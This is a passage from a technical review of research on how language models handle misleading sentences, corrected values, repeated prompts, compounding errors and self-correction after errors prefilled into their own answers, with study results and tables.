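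Another difference from garden paths is that the pull doesn't seem to come from the model having stored the sentence as true. If it did, the pull should have shrunk a great deal when Ding replaced the states of the Thursday sentence with states from a text where the same sentence followed the label *Mistake:*. Contrary to Ding's prediction, between 72% and 108% of the pull remained in the eight models.

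Models can also accept a correction without fully acting on it. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) reports that in coding tasks they acknowledged 93.5% of corrections but revised their work accordingly in only 86.4% of cases. In writing tasks they revised more often (94.3%) than they acknowledged (84.0%), so acknowledgement is a poor guide to whether a model has revised its work.

### How later words choose between old and new values

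If *Thursday* stays in the context unchanged, a model that answers *Monday* must give *Thursday* less weight when the question comes. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) measured this in dialogues where a user makes a request and may then change it. Each pair of dialogues was identical up to a closing cue, which either left the first value valid or replaced it. Blocking attention to the first value lowered its log-odds by an average of 14.7 nats when it was still valid and 6.3 nats when it had been replaced. The same states therefore had less than half as much influence after an update, though their influence was still large.

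Right after an update, all eight models depended more on the mention of the new value than on the mention of the old one. Four turns later, four depended on both about equally, and four depended more on the old one.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found a similar pattern in puzzles about objects in boxes. Probes on CodeLlama 13B could recover the contents of the box that the question asked about, but not the contents of all the boxes. The model apparently gathers the information it needs once the question appears, rather than keeping a list that it updates at each step. After *Remove the jar from Box 2*, it uses a kind of tag that makes *jar* a less likely answer whichever box the question is about, instead of editing the contents of Box 2.

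Such a method should get harder as old values accumulate. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, explain why with a one-layer model that copies a value with a probability equal to the attention it receives. Suppose there are $k$ old values with attention scores $s_1, \dots, s_k$ and a current one with score $s_c$. Among these, the current value gets the share

$$\frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_c} + e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_k}}$$

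If all the scores are equal, the current value's share is $1/(k+1)$ when there are $k$ old values, or 10% with nine. To stay reliable, the model has to score the current value above the old ones by a margin that grows with the number of updates.

Real models fail as this predicts. In one test, 331 of Qwen2.5 7B's 333 wrong answers were old values of the right variable. In a separate set of dialogues about preferences, when the model answered with an old value, a probe on its final state still gave the current value an average probability of 85%. Guo and colleagues then increased attention to the current value and reduced it to the old ones, which raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 42% to 89%. A program had to identify the current value for the model, so this tests the explanation but is not a general remedy. Repeating the current value just before the question raised Llama's accuracy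 to 65% and Mistral 7B's from 5% to 98%.

Telling a model to forget helps much less. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), Wang and Sun added an instruction to disregard earlier values, but accuracy after 100 updates rose by less than 10 percentage points. The errors clustered around the values just before the instruction. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), Chattaraj and Raj tested 39 models and found that in all of them, earlier values disrupted recall of later ones more than later values disrupted recall of earlier ones. People usually show the opposite pattern. Chattaraj and Raj leave open whether the architecture or the training is responsible.

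Guo and colleagues also tested two closed reasoning models on logs with 2,048 operations, such as moving parcels between slots. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although both got all 40 right when given the final state. Old values may not have caused these errors, since following thousands of moves that depend on one another is also a long calculation. Nobody outside the companies can check these models' states for the old values.

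### Reanalysis without changing an earlier state

Some models revise their earlier states. In *When Only Time Will Tell*, Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen (2024) reran BERT from the beginning of the sentence after each new word. In *The professor noticed the grant gained more attention*, BERT's state for *noticed* moved away from its final value as the model read *the grant*, then almost all the way back once it had read past *gained*. GPT-2 can't revise its earlier states. Its middle layers represented the ambiguous words differently from the same words in an unambiguous sentence, and that difference remained.

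In a left-to-right model, reanalysis adds a reading. The new states from *ran* onwards make the next sentence of the same kind easier, while the object reading remains at *the deer*, and later positions use both. Ding compares this with a theory of human misreading in *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations* (Slattery, Sturt and colleagues, 2013). In a model, the competing representations are at different words.

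The evidence comes from English sentences, mostly of one garden-path type, and the corrected statements all follow templates. Ding needed exact probabilities and access to the models' internal states, so the tests used open models with at most 70 billion parameters. Ding chose the formula for the residue after seeing results from two models, though results on held-out sentences later confirmed it. Ding also tried to strengthen the misreading in advance with openings like *The man had been tracking the deer since dawn*, but this attempt failed its own check, so the causal evidence comes mainly from swapping states.

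The residue is also distinct from a misunderstanding of what happened. Models often wrongly answer yes to *Did the man hunt the deer?*, but the sentences that produced more wrong answers didn't leave a larger residue.

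## Answering questions about misleading sentences, with and without a second look

Asking a question about a sentence is a direct way to find out how a reader understood it. In 2001, Kiel Christianson and colleagues asked people about sentences like the one about the man and the deer. Nearly 90% of the time, people correctly answered that the deer had run through the woods, but about 60% of the time they also said that the man had hunted it. Many of them seem to have found the right reading without giving up the wrong one.

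Li, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2, Llama 2 and two models that don't process text strictly from left to right, Flan-T5 and RoBERTa, on the question about hunting in *Incremental Comprehension of Garden-Path Sentences by Large Language Models*. They presented each of 24 sentences in five parts and compared the probabilities of *yes* and *no* after each part. A model that reanalysed the sentence should have switched to *no* at the disambiguating verb or soon after, but none did. With a comma after *hunted*, only Llama 2 switched to *no*.

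Li and colleagues also used probes to extract the grammatical structure of each sentence from the states of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. GPT-2 had shifted to the right structure in 12.5% of the sentences by the disambiguating verb, and in 16.7% by the end. For RoBERTa, which recomputes its earlier states when more text arrives, the figures were 29.2% and 45.8%. All four models are now several generations old.

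### When "yes" is a reasonable answer

*Yes* isn't clearly a mistake, because if a man was hunting and a deer ran into the woods, he may well have been hunting the deer. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, acknowledge that the accurate answer is "not necessarily". They still count *no* as right and *yes* as wrong, as earlier experiments did, but they add comparisons that help distinguish a misreading from a sensible guess.

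One comparison puts the clauses in the other order. *The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted* gives the same information and never suggests a wrong structure. Another makes the guess less tempting, as in *While the man hunted the child ran into the woods*. The third uses verbs like *wash*, which have a complete meaning without an object. In *While the boy washed the dog barked loudly*, the boy washed himself, so *no* is simply the correct answer to *Did the boy wash the dog?*

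People saw the sentence one word at a time, at half a second per word, and then had five seconds to answer. Each person got only one test sentence and one question, which left no chance to look back or to get used to the trick. The models had the whole sentence and the question in front of them, after a few solved examples that contained no garden paths. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from people and from Gemma 2 9B:

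| Sentence | People, garden path | People, clauses reordered | Gemma, garden path | Gemma, clauses reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *hunted the deer* | 13.3 | 19.8 | 14.9 | 22.4 |
| *hunted the child* | 48.0 | 56.0 | 36.4 | 55.0 |
| *washed the dog* | 30.4 | 63.7 | 20.3 | 46.2 |

The first row is poor evidence of lingering misreadings. Four out of five people said that the man hunted the deer even when the sentence had never misled them, and the garden path lowered their accuracy by only 6.5 percentage points, just short of statistical significance. Most of those *yes* answers must come from guessing what the man was hunting. With *washed*, the garden path lowered accuracy by 33 points for people and 26 for Gemma, so the misleading word order causes most of the errors there.

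Over all the conditions together, the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, got 78% right. People got 37% right on these questions but 95.4% on simple ones like *Did the deer run into the woods?*

Amouyal and colleagues also tried a task that doesn't suggest the wrong reading. They asked models to split each sentence in two. The deer sentence, for example, should become *The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods.* A program then checked whether *deer* was in the same sentence as *hunted*. Almost all the models were right more than 90% of the time on the reordered versions, so they could do the task and rarely added an object by guesswork. All of them did worse on the garden paths. This is better evidence of misreading than the answers about the deer, because the models made so few errors on the reordered sentences that other causes can explain only a few of the errors on the garden paths.

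Results on the two tasks partly agreed. When a sentence that a model had split correctly was compared with one it had split incorrectly, the model gave the right answer a higher probability for the correctly split sentence 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% expected by chance. The same errors appeared in pictures. Given the sentence about the boy and the dog, the image generator DALL-E 3 drew a boy washing a dog, but it drew the scene correctly when the clauses were reordered.

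### Larger models and apparent typing errors

Another way to avoid leading questions is to let the model finish the sentence. Cao and Schuler (2025), in *Are Larger Language Models Better at Disambiguation?*, used 30 beginnings like this one:

> The householder told the builder that he had arranged to pay that the bill

At first, the householder seems to be telling the builder about an arrangement to pay, but the second *that* rules this out. The words *that he had arranged to pay* must instead identify the builder, and *the bill* must begin what the householder tells him, as in *that the bill was fair*. A model that parses the sentence this way will continue with a verb, while one that keeps the first reading may continue with *in two weeks*, as if *the bill* were what the householder had arranged to pay.

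For each sentence beginning, Cao and Schuler sampled 50 continuations from models in five families, ranging from GPT-2 to Llama 2, and used a parser to check whether *the bill* had become the subject of a clause. Larger models produced grammatical continuations less often.

They suspected that the larger models were treating the second *that* as a typing error. To test this, they removed the start of the sentence, leaving *The householder had arranged to pay that the bill*, which has no obvious grammatical ending. Larger models more often continued as though *that* weren't there, for example with *to the landlord*. Smaller models more often ignored the beginning and treated *the bill* as the start of a new clause.

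So the smaller models may have done well on the original sentences only because they made little use of how those sentences began. The larger models used more of the context, but they kept the first reading and disregarded the word that contradicted it. That is reasonable for web text, where a stray *that* is probably more common than this construction. In a third test, the models chose between *himself* and *herself* at the end of a longer sentence. Larger models again chose wrongly more often, though the trend was weak, and Cao and Schuler note that it might reverse in models larger than those they tested.

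### GPT-5 on seven kinds of hard sentence

*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), by Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, extends the question-answering method to 31 models and seven kinds of sentence. Four kinds are garden paths. Each has a control sentence that says the same thing without misleading the reader, such as *The chef which was hired last month worked overtime*. These are the percentages of correct answers, where the correct answer to each question shown is *no*:

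| Garden path | Question | People | GPT-5 | GPT-5 on the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods | Did the man hunt the deer? | 13.3 | 32 | 27 |
| The policeman saw the lights were off | Did the policeman see the lights? | 29.7 | 45 | 53 |
| The complex houses married soldiers | Are there complex houses? | 18.5 | 45 | 80 |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime | Did the chef hire someone? | 41.7 | 65 | 98 |

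In the third sentence, *houses* is a verb, and the complex provides homes for soldiers.

The other three kinds are hard for different reasons. *The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat* has one clause inside another inside a third. *No head injury is too trivial to be ignored* literally means that people can ignore any head injury, though most readers take it to mean the opposite. In *The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain*, readers may confuse the two people.

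GPT-5 averaged 46.8% on the garden paths and 93.7% on the other three kinds. People found them about equally hard, averaging 25.8% and 32.4%. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that most of the other sentences strain working memory, which a model has plenty of, while a garden path requires the reader to discard an interpretation. They leave this conjecture for later work to test.

Much of the gap also appears on the control sentences, which are not misleading. On these, GPT-5 averages 64.5% for the four garden-path types and 96.3% for the other three, a difference about two thirds the size of the 47-point gap. The questions themselves seem to be the problem. For example, it is hard to see that the lights are off without seeing the lights. GPT-5 also answered the deer question slightly better after the garden path than after the control.

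The last two rows of the table are more informative because GPT-5 gave the expected answer to most of the control sentences. Its drops of 35 and 33 points must therefore come mainly from the misleading structure. It misread many of the misleading sentences even though it had the whole text available when it answered.

A general preference for *yes* could also lower scores when the right answer is *no*. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) finds such a preference in answers to questions like *Did the bartender blend the cocktail?* But this would affect the control sentences as well. GPT-5 also got every question right about sentences like the one with the banker and the barber, where *no* is the right answer to *Did the barber climb the mountain?*

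### Reasoning before answering

GPT-5 is a reasoning model, which means that it can write a long working-out before its answer. OpenAI doesn't let users turn this off completely, so the scores above come from its low-effort setting. Amouyal and colleagues then compared them with scores at high effort. For the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, they compared reasoning with no reasoning at all. The table shows the change in percentage points for some of the models, with each garden-path type named after a word in its example:

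| Model | *hunted* | *saw* | *houses* | *hired* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +55 | +47 | +36 | +29 |
| o3 | +21 | +16 | +12 | +2 |
| o4-mini | +2 | −3 | +3 | +3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0 | +44 | +5 | +25 |
| Qwen3 8B | −27 | +17 | −19 | +23 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | −35 | −28 | −51 | −34 |
| DeepSeek 7B | −30 | −29 | −26 | −17 |

With high effort, GPT-5 averaged 88.9% over all seven kinds of sentence. It had little room to improve on the three kinds without garden paths, so nearly all of its gain came from the other four.

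Writing out its working should help a model. Suppose it begins with *The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods.* The model computes the states of these new words with the whole original sentence, including *ran*, already in context. When it answers, it can attend to this restatement, in which the deer is not the object of *hunted*.

But the largest gain, on the deer question, can't be mostly a recovery from misreading. At low effort, GPT-5 had done no worse on the garden path than on its control, so there was no garden-path effect to remove. The extra reasoning probably led it to apply a stricter standard of evidence rather than reparse the sentence, and to choose *no* over the other permitted answer because the sentence doesn't say what the man hunted.

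The gains on *houses* and *hired* are better evidence of reanalysis. GPT-5 rose to about 81% on *houses* and 94% on *hired*, close to its low-effort scores on the unambiguous versions. But at high effort it still did better on the control sentences than on the garden paths for every type except *hunted*.

Reasoning often made small models less accurate. Qwen3 0.6B fell from 36% to about 1% on the deer question. Some of these losses may come from the scoring. Without reasoning, Amouyal and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the answers over eight versions of the prompt, but with reasoning they ran each model only once, because of the cost. A model that slightly favours *yes* on every sentence can score 40% when the score is an average probability, and close to zero when it settles on *yes* after reasoning, even if its interpretation of the sentence hasn't changed. Scoring can't explain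 all the losses, though, because the same model fell from 65% to 14% on *houses*, where it had favoured the right answer without reasoning.

Large models don't always benefit from reasoning either. With reasoning, Qwen3 32B improved greatly on two types, but it got only about 5% right on the deer question with or without it. In their earlier study, Amouyal and colleagues found that simply asking models to think step by step made no significant difference.

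This comparison includes no models newer than GPT-5 and no closed models from Anthropic or Google. It also doesn't show whether the successful models use their reasoning to restate the sentence, try a second parse, or write an explicit retraction, as reasoning models often do in mathematics.

### Reading the text twice

A model that sees the later words from the start should have less trouble with a garden-path sentence. *Garden Path Recovery in Causal and Masked Language Models* (Baitalik and Datta, 2026) compares two versions of GPT-2 with three BERT-type models. For sentences like the one about the deer, the misleading version raised the surprisal of the disambiguating word (*ran* in that example) by an average of 6.2 in the GPT-2 models and 2.5 in the BERT-type models. Baitalik and Datta warn that the comparison is rough, because the BERT-type models also use the words after the disambiguating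 word to predict it.

Repeating the text gives a left-to-right model some of the same access, because the second *deer* can attend to the first *ran*. In the first layer, the value stored at *ran* contains only the word and its position. From the second layer on, it can also contain information about the sentence up to that point. The model can therefore represent the second *deer* as the subject of *ran* without revising anything.

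The same applies to a long prompt in which the question comes last. On the first pass, the model processes the text without access to the question, but on the second pass, the question comes before every word of the text.

Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added *Read the question again:* and a second copy of the question to the prompt. They found from Llama 2's attention weights that words in the second copy attended to words that come later in the first. With the older OpenAI model text-davinci-003, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 19.5% to 24.8% when the model answered directly and from 59.0% to 61.6% when it reasoned step by step.

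Repeating the question in the prompt improved the results of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, in 71% of the comparisons. But its accuracy on a set of algebra questions fell from 63.8% to 59.5% when the prompt didn't tell it to reason. Accuracy peaked when the question appeared two or three times and then declined, perhaps because further repetition makes the model more likely to repeat the question instead of answering it.

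The clearest results come from Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*. They gave seven commercial models, including versions of Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude, the whole prompt twice. When the models answered without reasoning, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and never significantly reduced it. Their threshold for significance was lenient, but chance would produce only about seven significant results, half of them drops in accuracy.

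Repeating the prompt helped most when its original order had made the task harder. In multiple-choice tests, the gains were larger when the options came before the question. When Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite read a list of 50 names and then had to give the 25th, repetition raised its accuracy from 21.3% to 97.3%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not improve results, so the benefit comes from the repeated words and not just the extra computation.

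When the models reasoned step by step, the benefit of reading the prompt twice nearly disappeared, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues expected this, because reasoning often starts by repeating parts of the prompt. Restating a question and reading it twice seem partly interchangeable.

What the prompt repeats also matters. Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, repeated only the question, three or five times, in reading-comprehension tests and found no significant gain for any of five models. This would be expected with causal attention when the question comes after the passage, because the first copy of the question can already attend to the whole passage, and extra copies don't change the passage's states.

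However, putting the question both before and after the passage didn't help either, even though it lets the model read the passage with the question in mind. This is perhaps partly because the tests were too easy to show a difference. On one set of questions, most of the models were already right more than 90% of the time.

Repetition also helps with text embeddings, the lists of numbers that search engines use to compare the meanings of texts. A common way to make one is to average a model's states over all the words, but the states for early words lack information about later ones. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) describes giving the model the text twice, with an instruction to rewrite it, and averaging only the states of the second copy. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that such embeddings do substantially better in search and similarity tests.

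A chatbot given a repeated prompt differs because it can still attend to the first copy when it answers. None of these repetition experiments used garden-path sentences. A second copy should make the correct reading easier to find, but the model's representation of the first *deer* would still reflect the initial misreading, and Ding's results suggest that this could keep influencing later text.

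Doubling a prompt's length by repeating it doubles the memory needed for stored keys and values, and takes about four times the computation for attention, which compares pairs of positions. Leviathan and colleagues measured no delay for most prompts, because the hardware processes all the positions at once, but Claude models took longer with very long ones.

Widjaja and colleagues tried to keep the benefit of repetition while using less memory and computation. They tested models from three families, including Google's recent Gemma 4. For Qwen2.5 3B, repeating the whole prompt raised average accuracy on seven tests from 66.9% to 68.5%, although accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 62.5% to 60.3%. Their method repeats only the 15% of tokens that a small added network predicts will have the highest surprisal. It raised average accuracy to 68.3%, with no loss on MMLU, and used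 59% of the memory and 79% of the computation of full repetition.

Choosing tokens by surprisal makes sense if the aim is to repeat what the model couldn't have guessed from the context, but it might pick the wrong word in a garden-path sentence. *Ran* is the surprising word, but the model had already read *the deer* when it first reached *ran*. The model needs to reread *the deer*, which it found easy to predict.

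## Continuing from an error placed in the model's own answer

A model can be misled by words it wrote itself, as well as by a garden-path sentence that someone else wrote. If it samples a wrong token, it has to continue from that token, and some critics argue that a long answer must therefore go wrong.

### The compounding-error argument

The best-known version comes from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. In March 2024, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun argued that every new token has some probability of taking the answer out of the set of reasonable answers. If that probability is $e$ for each token, an answer of $n$ tokens stays inside the set with probability

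$$P = (1-e)^n$$

As calculated earlier, a 200-token answer has only about a 13% chance of containing no error when the error rate is 1% per token. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that this probability halves about every 70 tokens at an error rate of 1%, and about every 700 at 0.1%. LeCun concludes that developers should give up token-by-token generation and build systems that plan an answer in an abstract form before turning it into text.

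With a 1% error rate, the formula gives a 2,000-token answer, or about three pages, roughly two chances in a billion of being correct. Yet models do write coherent multi-page answers, as *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) points out. So something in the calculation is wrong, but it could be the error rate rather than the formula. With one error per 100,000 tokens, the same formula gives the three-page answer a 98% chance of being correct.

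### What the formula assumes

The formula needs a definition of an error. Bachmann and Nagarajan's version allows only one correct answer, which suits the path-finding puzzle but not most writing, where *big* may be as correct as *large*. LeCun's version allows a set of reasonable answers, so $e$ must be the probability of leaving that set, which is smaller than the probability of departing from one reference text and much harder to measure.

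LeCun calls the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". Suppose half of all questions are easy and the model never makes a mistake on them, while on the other half it has a 2% chance of an error at each token. The average error rate is still 1%, but the share of 200-token answers without an error is now

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.98^{200} \approx 51\%$$

instead of 13%. Errors that cluster in some answers leave more of the others intact.

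Errors may also cluster within an answer. Arbuzov and colleagues divide its tokens into $k$ key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and the rest, which mostly follow from grammar and the preceding text:

$$P \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend noticeably on distant context, and they expect the error rate on the other tokens to approach zero.

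Concentrating the errors in a few tokens doesn't by itself make an error-free answer more likely, though. If all the errors in a 200-token answer fall on 18 key tokens, an average error rate of 1% gives each key token an 11% chance of being wrong. The probability of an answer without errors is then $0.889^{18} \approx 12\%$, slightly lower than if every token had a 1% chance of being wrong. Arbuzov and colleagues get a slower decline in this probability only because they assume that the number of key tokens, $k$, grows more slowly than the length of the text, or stops growing. This is plausible for an answer that makes one decision and then explains it, but less so for a long proof. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

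### If a model can return to the right track

The formula also assumes that a model never recovers from an error. In the interview, Lex Fridman asked whether there might be a pull back towards the truth, since the training text presumably contains a lot of it. LeCun didn't think so, because training can cover only a tiny share of all possible prompts. Even a fairly weak pull would completely change the formula's result.

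Miranda suggests comparing the formula with a model that has two conditions, on track and off track, and some chance of moving in either direction. Let $a$ be the probability of leaving the right track at each step, $r$ the probability of returning to it, and $p_t$ the probability of being on track after $t$ steps. Then

$$p_{t+1} = (1-a)\,p_t + r\,(1-p_t)$$

In the long run, $p_t$ settles at the value that this equation leaves unchanged, which is

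$$p = \frac{r}{a+r}$$

For example, if $a = 0.01$ and $r = 0.1$, the model is on track $0.1/0.11 \approx 91\%$ of the time. On average, it stays on track for 100 steps and then takes 10 steps to recover from an error. The probability of being on track drops to about 92% within the first 20 steps and then stays near 91%, so it is almost the same after 200 tokens as after 20,000.

The result depends heavily on $r$. The model is on track half the time if $r$ is 0.01, but only 9% of the time if $r$ is 0.001. If $r$ is 0, the result is the same as LeCun's formula.

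Even when a model can recover from errors, the chance that 200 tokens contain none is still 13%. An error in a worked calculation doesn't matter if the model corrects it and ends with the right number, but it does matter in code that has to run exactly as written.

### The same error in two places

Researchers can test whether a model recovers from an error by putting one into its answer and letting it continue. Text placed at the start of a model's answer in this way is called a prefill. But if the model doesn't correct the error, it may just lack the knowledge to do so.

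*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates the two explanations by presenting each error twice. In one version, the user asks for the answer to 1 + 1, and the prefill is *The answer is 3.* The model ends its turn there without correcting the error. In the other version, the user's message contains the same words, and the model replies that this is wrong and the answer is 2. The model evidently has the information needed to correct the error in both cases.

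Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

$$B = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's answer})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

where "correct" means that the model finishes with the right answer. $B$ is 0 if the position of the error makes no difference and 1 if the model never recovers from errors in its own answer that it can fix in the user's message. For example, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer to school mathematics problems 65.2% of the time when the user's message contained the error, but only 1.9% of the time when its own answer did. Its blind spot is therefore $1 - 0.019/0.652 = 97\%$.

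Tsui tested 14 open models without long reasoning on three sets of errors: 286 simple questions like the one above, 1,313 school mathematics problems with an error inserted into the solution, and 448 harder problems with errors that language models had really made. The blind spot averaged 64.5%. These are the average percentages of right answers, including a version where Tsui added the word *Wait* after the error:

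| Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's answer | Error in the model's answer, then *Wait* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| School mathematics | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

Models varied widely around these averages. On the simple questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own answers and Qwen3 32B from 0.4%. All these models generate text left to right, so that method doesn't make failure to recover inevitable. Two closed models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%. Both are now old, and outsiders can't repeat the test on most closed models because those models don't allow prefills.

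These results don't give a value for $r$, the chance of returning at each step, because many of the prefills are finished answers. A model can stop after a finished answer, leaving no further steps in which to recover.

### Whose words they are, and whose turn it is

The two versions contain the same question and the same error, but the marker that opens the model's turn comes before the error in the prefill version and after it in the other. In the prefill version, the states of *The answer is 3* can therefore include the information that the model is the speaker, because causal attention gives them access to earlier tokens.

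To test whether this information matters, Tsui measured the average difference between the two versions in the state of the error's last token. Subtracting this difference while Llama 3.1 8B processed errors in its own answers raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%. A random change of the same size raised it to only 2.8%. The subtraction also helped on the other two sets of problems, so its effect isn't specific to one kind of error. It worked in Qwen2.5 7B too, though less clearly on the simple questions, where that model's blind spot was already small.

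This doesn't show that the model is reluctant to contradict itself. The model has to start a new turn and reply when the error is in the user's message, but after its own *The answer is 3.*, the most natural continuation is often to stop. Tsui notes that the experiment can't separate the two explanations, because changing the speaker also changes the position in the conversation.

### What "Wait" and 5,306 examples can do

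Adding *Wait* reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word gives no hint about what the error is, so the models must already have been able to find it. *But* and *However* also helped, though less on most of the problems. Stopping right after *Wait* would be unnatural, and in ordinary text such a word often precedes a change of mind.

*Wait* seems to work differently from the adjustment to the model's states. In both models Tsui examined, the word barely moved the states in the direction that distinguishes the user's words from the model's own.

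All the prefills in the benchmark are wrong, so a model that abandoned its answer whenever it read *Wait* would lose nothing. In normal use, many answers are right, and the word might lead the model to abandon some of them, so the benchmark results don't justify adding it to every answer. A model that corrects itself unprompted has to give *Wait* a high probability after errors and a low one elsewhere.

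Tsui traces the problem to the examples that developers use to turn a model into an assistant. In most of the ordinary collections Tsui examined, the median example contains none of the words counted as signs of correction (*Wait*, *But*, *However*, *No*, *Hold on*, *Alternatively* and *Hmm*), and 95% of examples contain at most one. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170. Part of this difference must come from length, since reasoning models write much longer texts. Also, *but* often doesn't signal a correction. Still, polished answers plausibly give a model little training in how to continue after a mistake.

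A training experiment supports this explanation. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections, going through them twice. The table shows its percentage of right answers after an error in its own answer, along with the blind spot:

| Problems | Right answers before | Right answers after | Blind spot before | Blind spot after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 13.6 | 61.9 | 82.9 | 8.8 |
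| School mathematics | 1.9 | 36.3 | 97.1 | 34.7 |
| Harder mathematics | 2.0 | 23.2 | 88.9 | 21.2 |

On average, the blind spot shrank by 76.0%. The blind spot is a ratio, so it can also shrink when a model gets worse at correcting the user's errors, which happened on the first two sets. But the large gains in the third column show that most of the improvement was real. More than 98% of the training examples came from outside mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correction rather than better arithmetic. Reasoning models, which train on many more texts of this kind, had almost no blind spot.

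### Errors that models make themselves

Inserted errors may be unusually easy for a model to fix, because someone else chose them and the model might never have made them. Tsui therefore also collected errors that smaller Llama and Qwen models had made and left uncorrected in their answers, then showed each model its own errors in a user message. The models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

This result is much weaker than 64.5%, but the two figures measure different things: the blind spot compares success rates for the two positions, while the new figure is the share of uncorrected errors that a model could fix once they came from the user. The model had the knowledge to fix those errors but didn't use it. The other 90% or so are ambiguous, because the model may have been unable to fix many of them in any position, which would often be why it made them. Tsui accepts that 64.5% isn't an estimate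 of how often models fail to correct themselves in use.

An error may also lead to others, an effect that Muru Zhang and colleagues named "hallucination snowballing" in 2023. According to *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026), the models in that work justified an early wrong answer with further false claims, which they identified as false when asked about them separately. This suggested that a model's earlier output could lead it to make false claims that it could otherwise recognize as false.

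Sadi and colleagues tested this explanation on 111 answers from three newer models. Each answer contained a wrong fact followed by at least one claim that built on it. They cut the answer off at the wrong fact, put the correct one in its place, and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

In the 97 cases where the model continued after both the correct fact and a different wrong one, later errors appeared in 45% of answers after the correct fact and 39% after the wrong one, a difference that could easily be chance. If the first error had kept the models from using facts they had learned, later errors should have been less common after the correct fact. When Sadi and colleagues asked for the fact on its own, the models got it right in only 2 of 111 cases. The questions were about obscure facts, whereas the 2023 study used facts that the models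 had learned, so the older explanation may still hold for facts of that kind.

The drop from 92.5% to 48.1% is also weaker evidence of snowballing than it looks, because Sadi and colleagues picked answers in which a further claim had already followed the wrong fact. Other continuations would probably contain fewer errors on average even if the first fact had no influence on them. Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the later errors may have been independent inventions. None of the original answers corrected itself, but few could have, given how they were chosen. Of the 111 original answers, 72 came from one model with 7 billion parameters.

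### Taking back an answer

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) studies errors that models made themselves and had the knowledge to catch. Asked for a politician born in New York City, a model might answer *Hillary Clinton*, who was born in Chicago. Yang and Jia kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies to separate questions, such as where Hillary Clinton was born, contradicted it. They then gave the model its own answer as a prefill and counted how often it went on to say that the answer was wrong. They call this retraction, even if the model doesn't find a better answer.

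They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest retraction rate, withdrawing 25.8% of its wrong answers on questions like the one about New York. The lowest rate was 1.5%, for Olmo 2 7B on questions that name a celebrity's parent and ask for the child. When the models did retract an answer, that answer was wrong between 77% and 99% of the time.

Stopping too early explains only some of the failures to retract a wrong answer. On the questions about birthplaces and professions, Llama stopped right after the answer 74% of the time. Qwen2.5 7B almost never stopped there, yet it retracted only 11% of its wrong answers.

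To find out how retracted answers differed from the rest, Yang and Jia trained probes on the states after right and wrong answers to unrelated quiz questions. On the new questions, these probes were poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. Yang and Jia say the probes measure the model's momentary belief, which can conflict with the answer the same model gives when asked the question separately. The state after *Hillary Clinton* may therefore represent the answer as correct even though the model can give her birthplace when asked.

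Pushing the state of the answer's last token towards "wrong", while leaving the states of later tokens alone, made all three models retract more than 70% of their answers. Pushing it towards "correct" stopped nearly all retractions. The test sets include correct answers, so the push towards "wrong" also makes models retract many answers they should keep. The intervention therefore shows what triggers a retraction, but it doesn't make models more accurate.

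The change works partly by getting the model to write more. With it, Llama stopped right after the answer in only 0.2% of cases and often added details such as a birthplace. At later positions, the model can compare those new words with the question. Later positions also attended more to the answer. In mathematics problems where Llama had made a mistake partway through, the same change at the mistaken token led to the right final answer 20% of the time.

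Training can make the trigger for retraction more accurate. Yang and Jia trained models to retract wrong answers and stand by right ones, and the models learned to do this on questions similar to those in training. Afterwards, the probes distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately, and the same direction in the model's states still controlled retraction.

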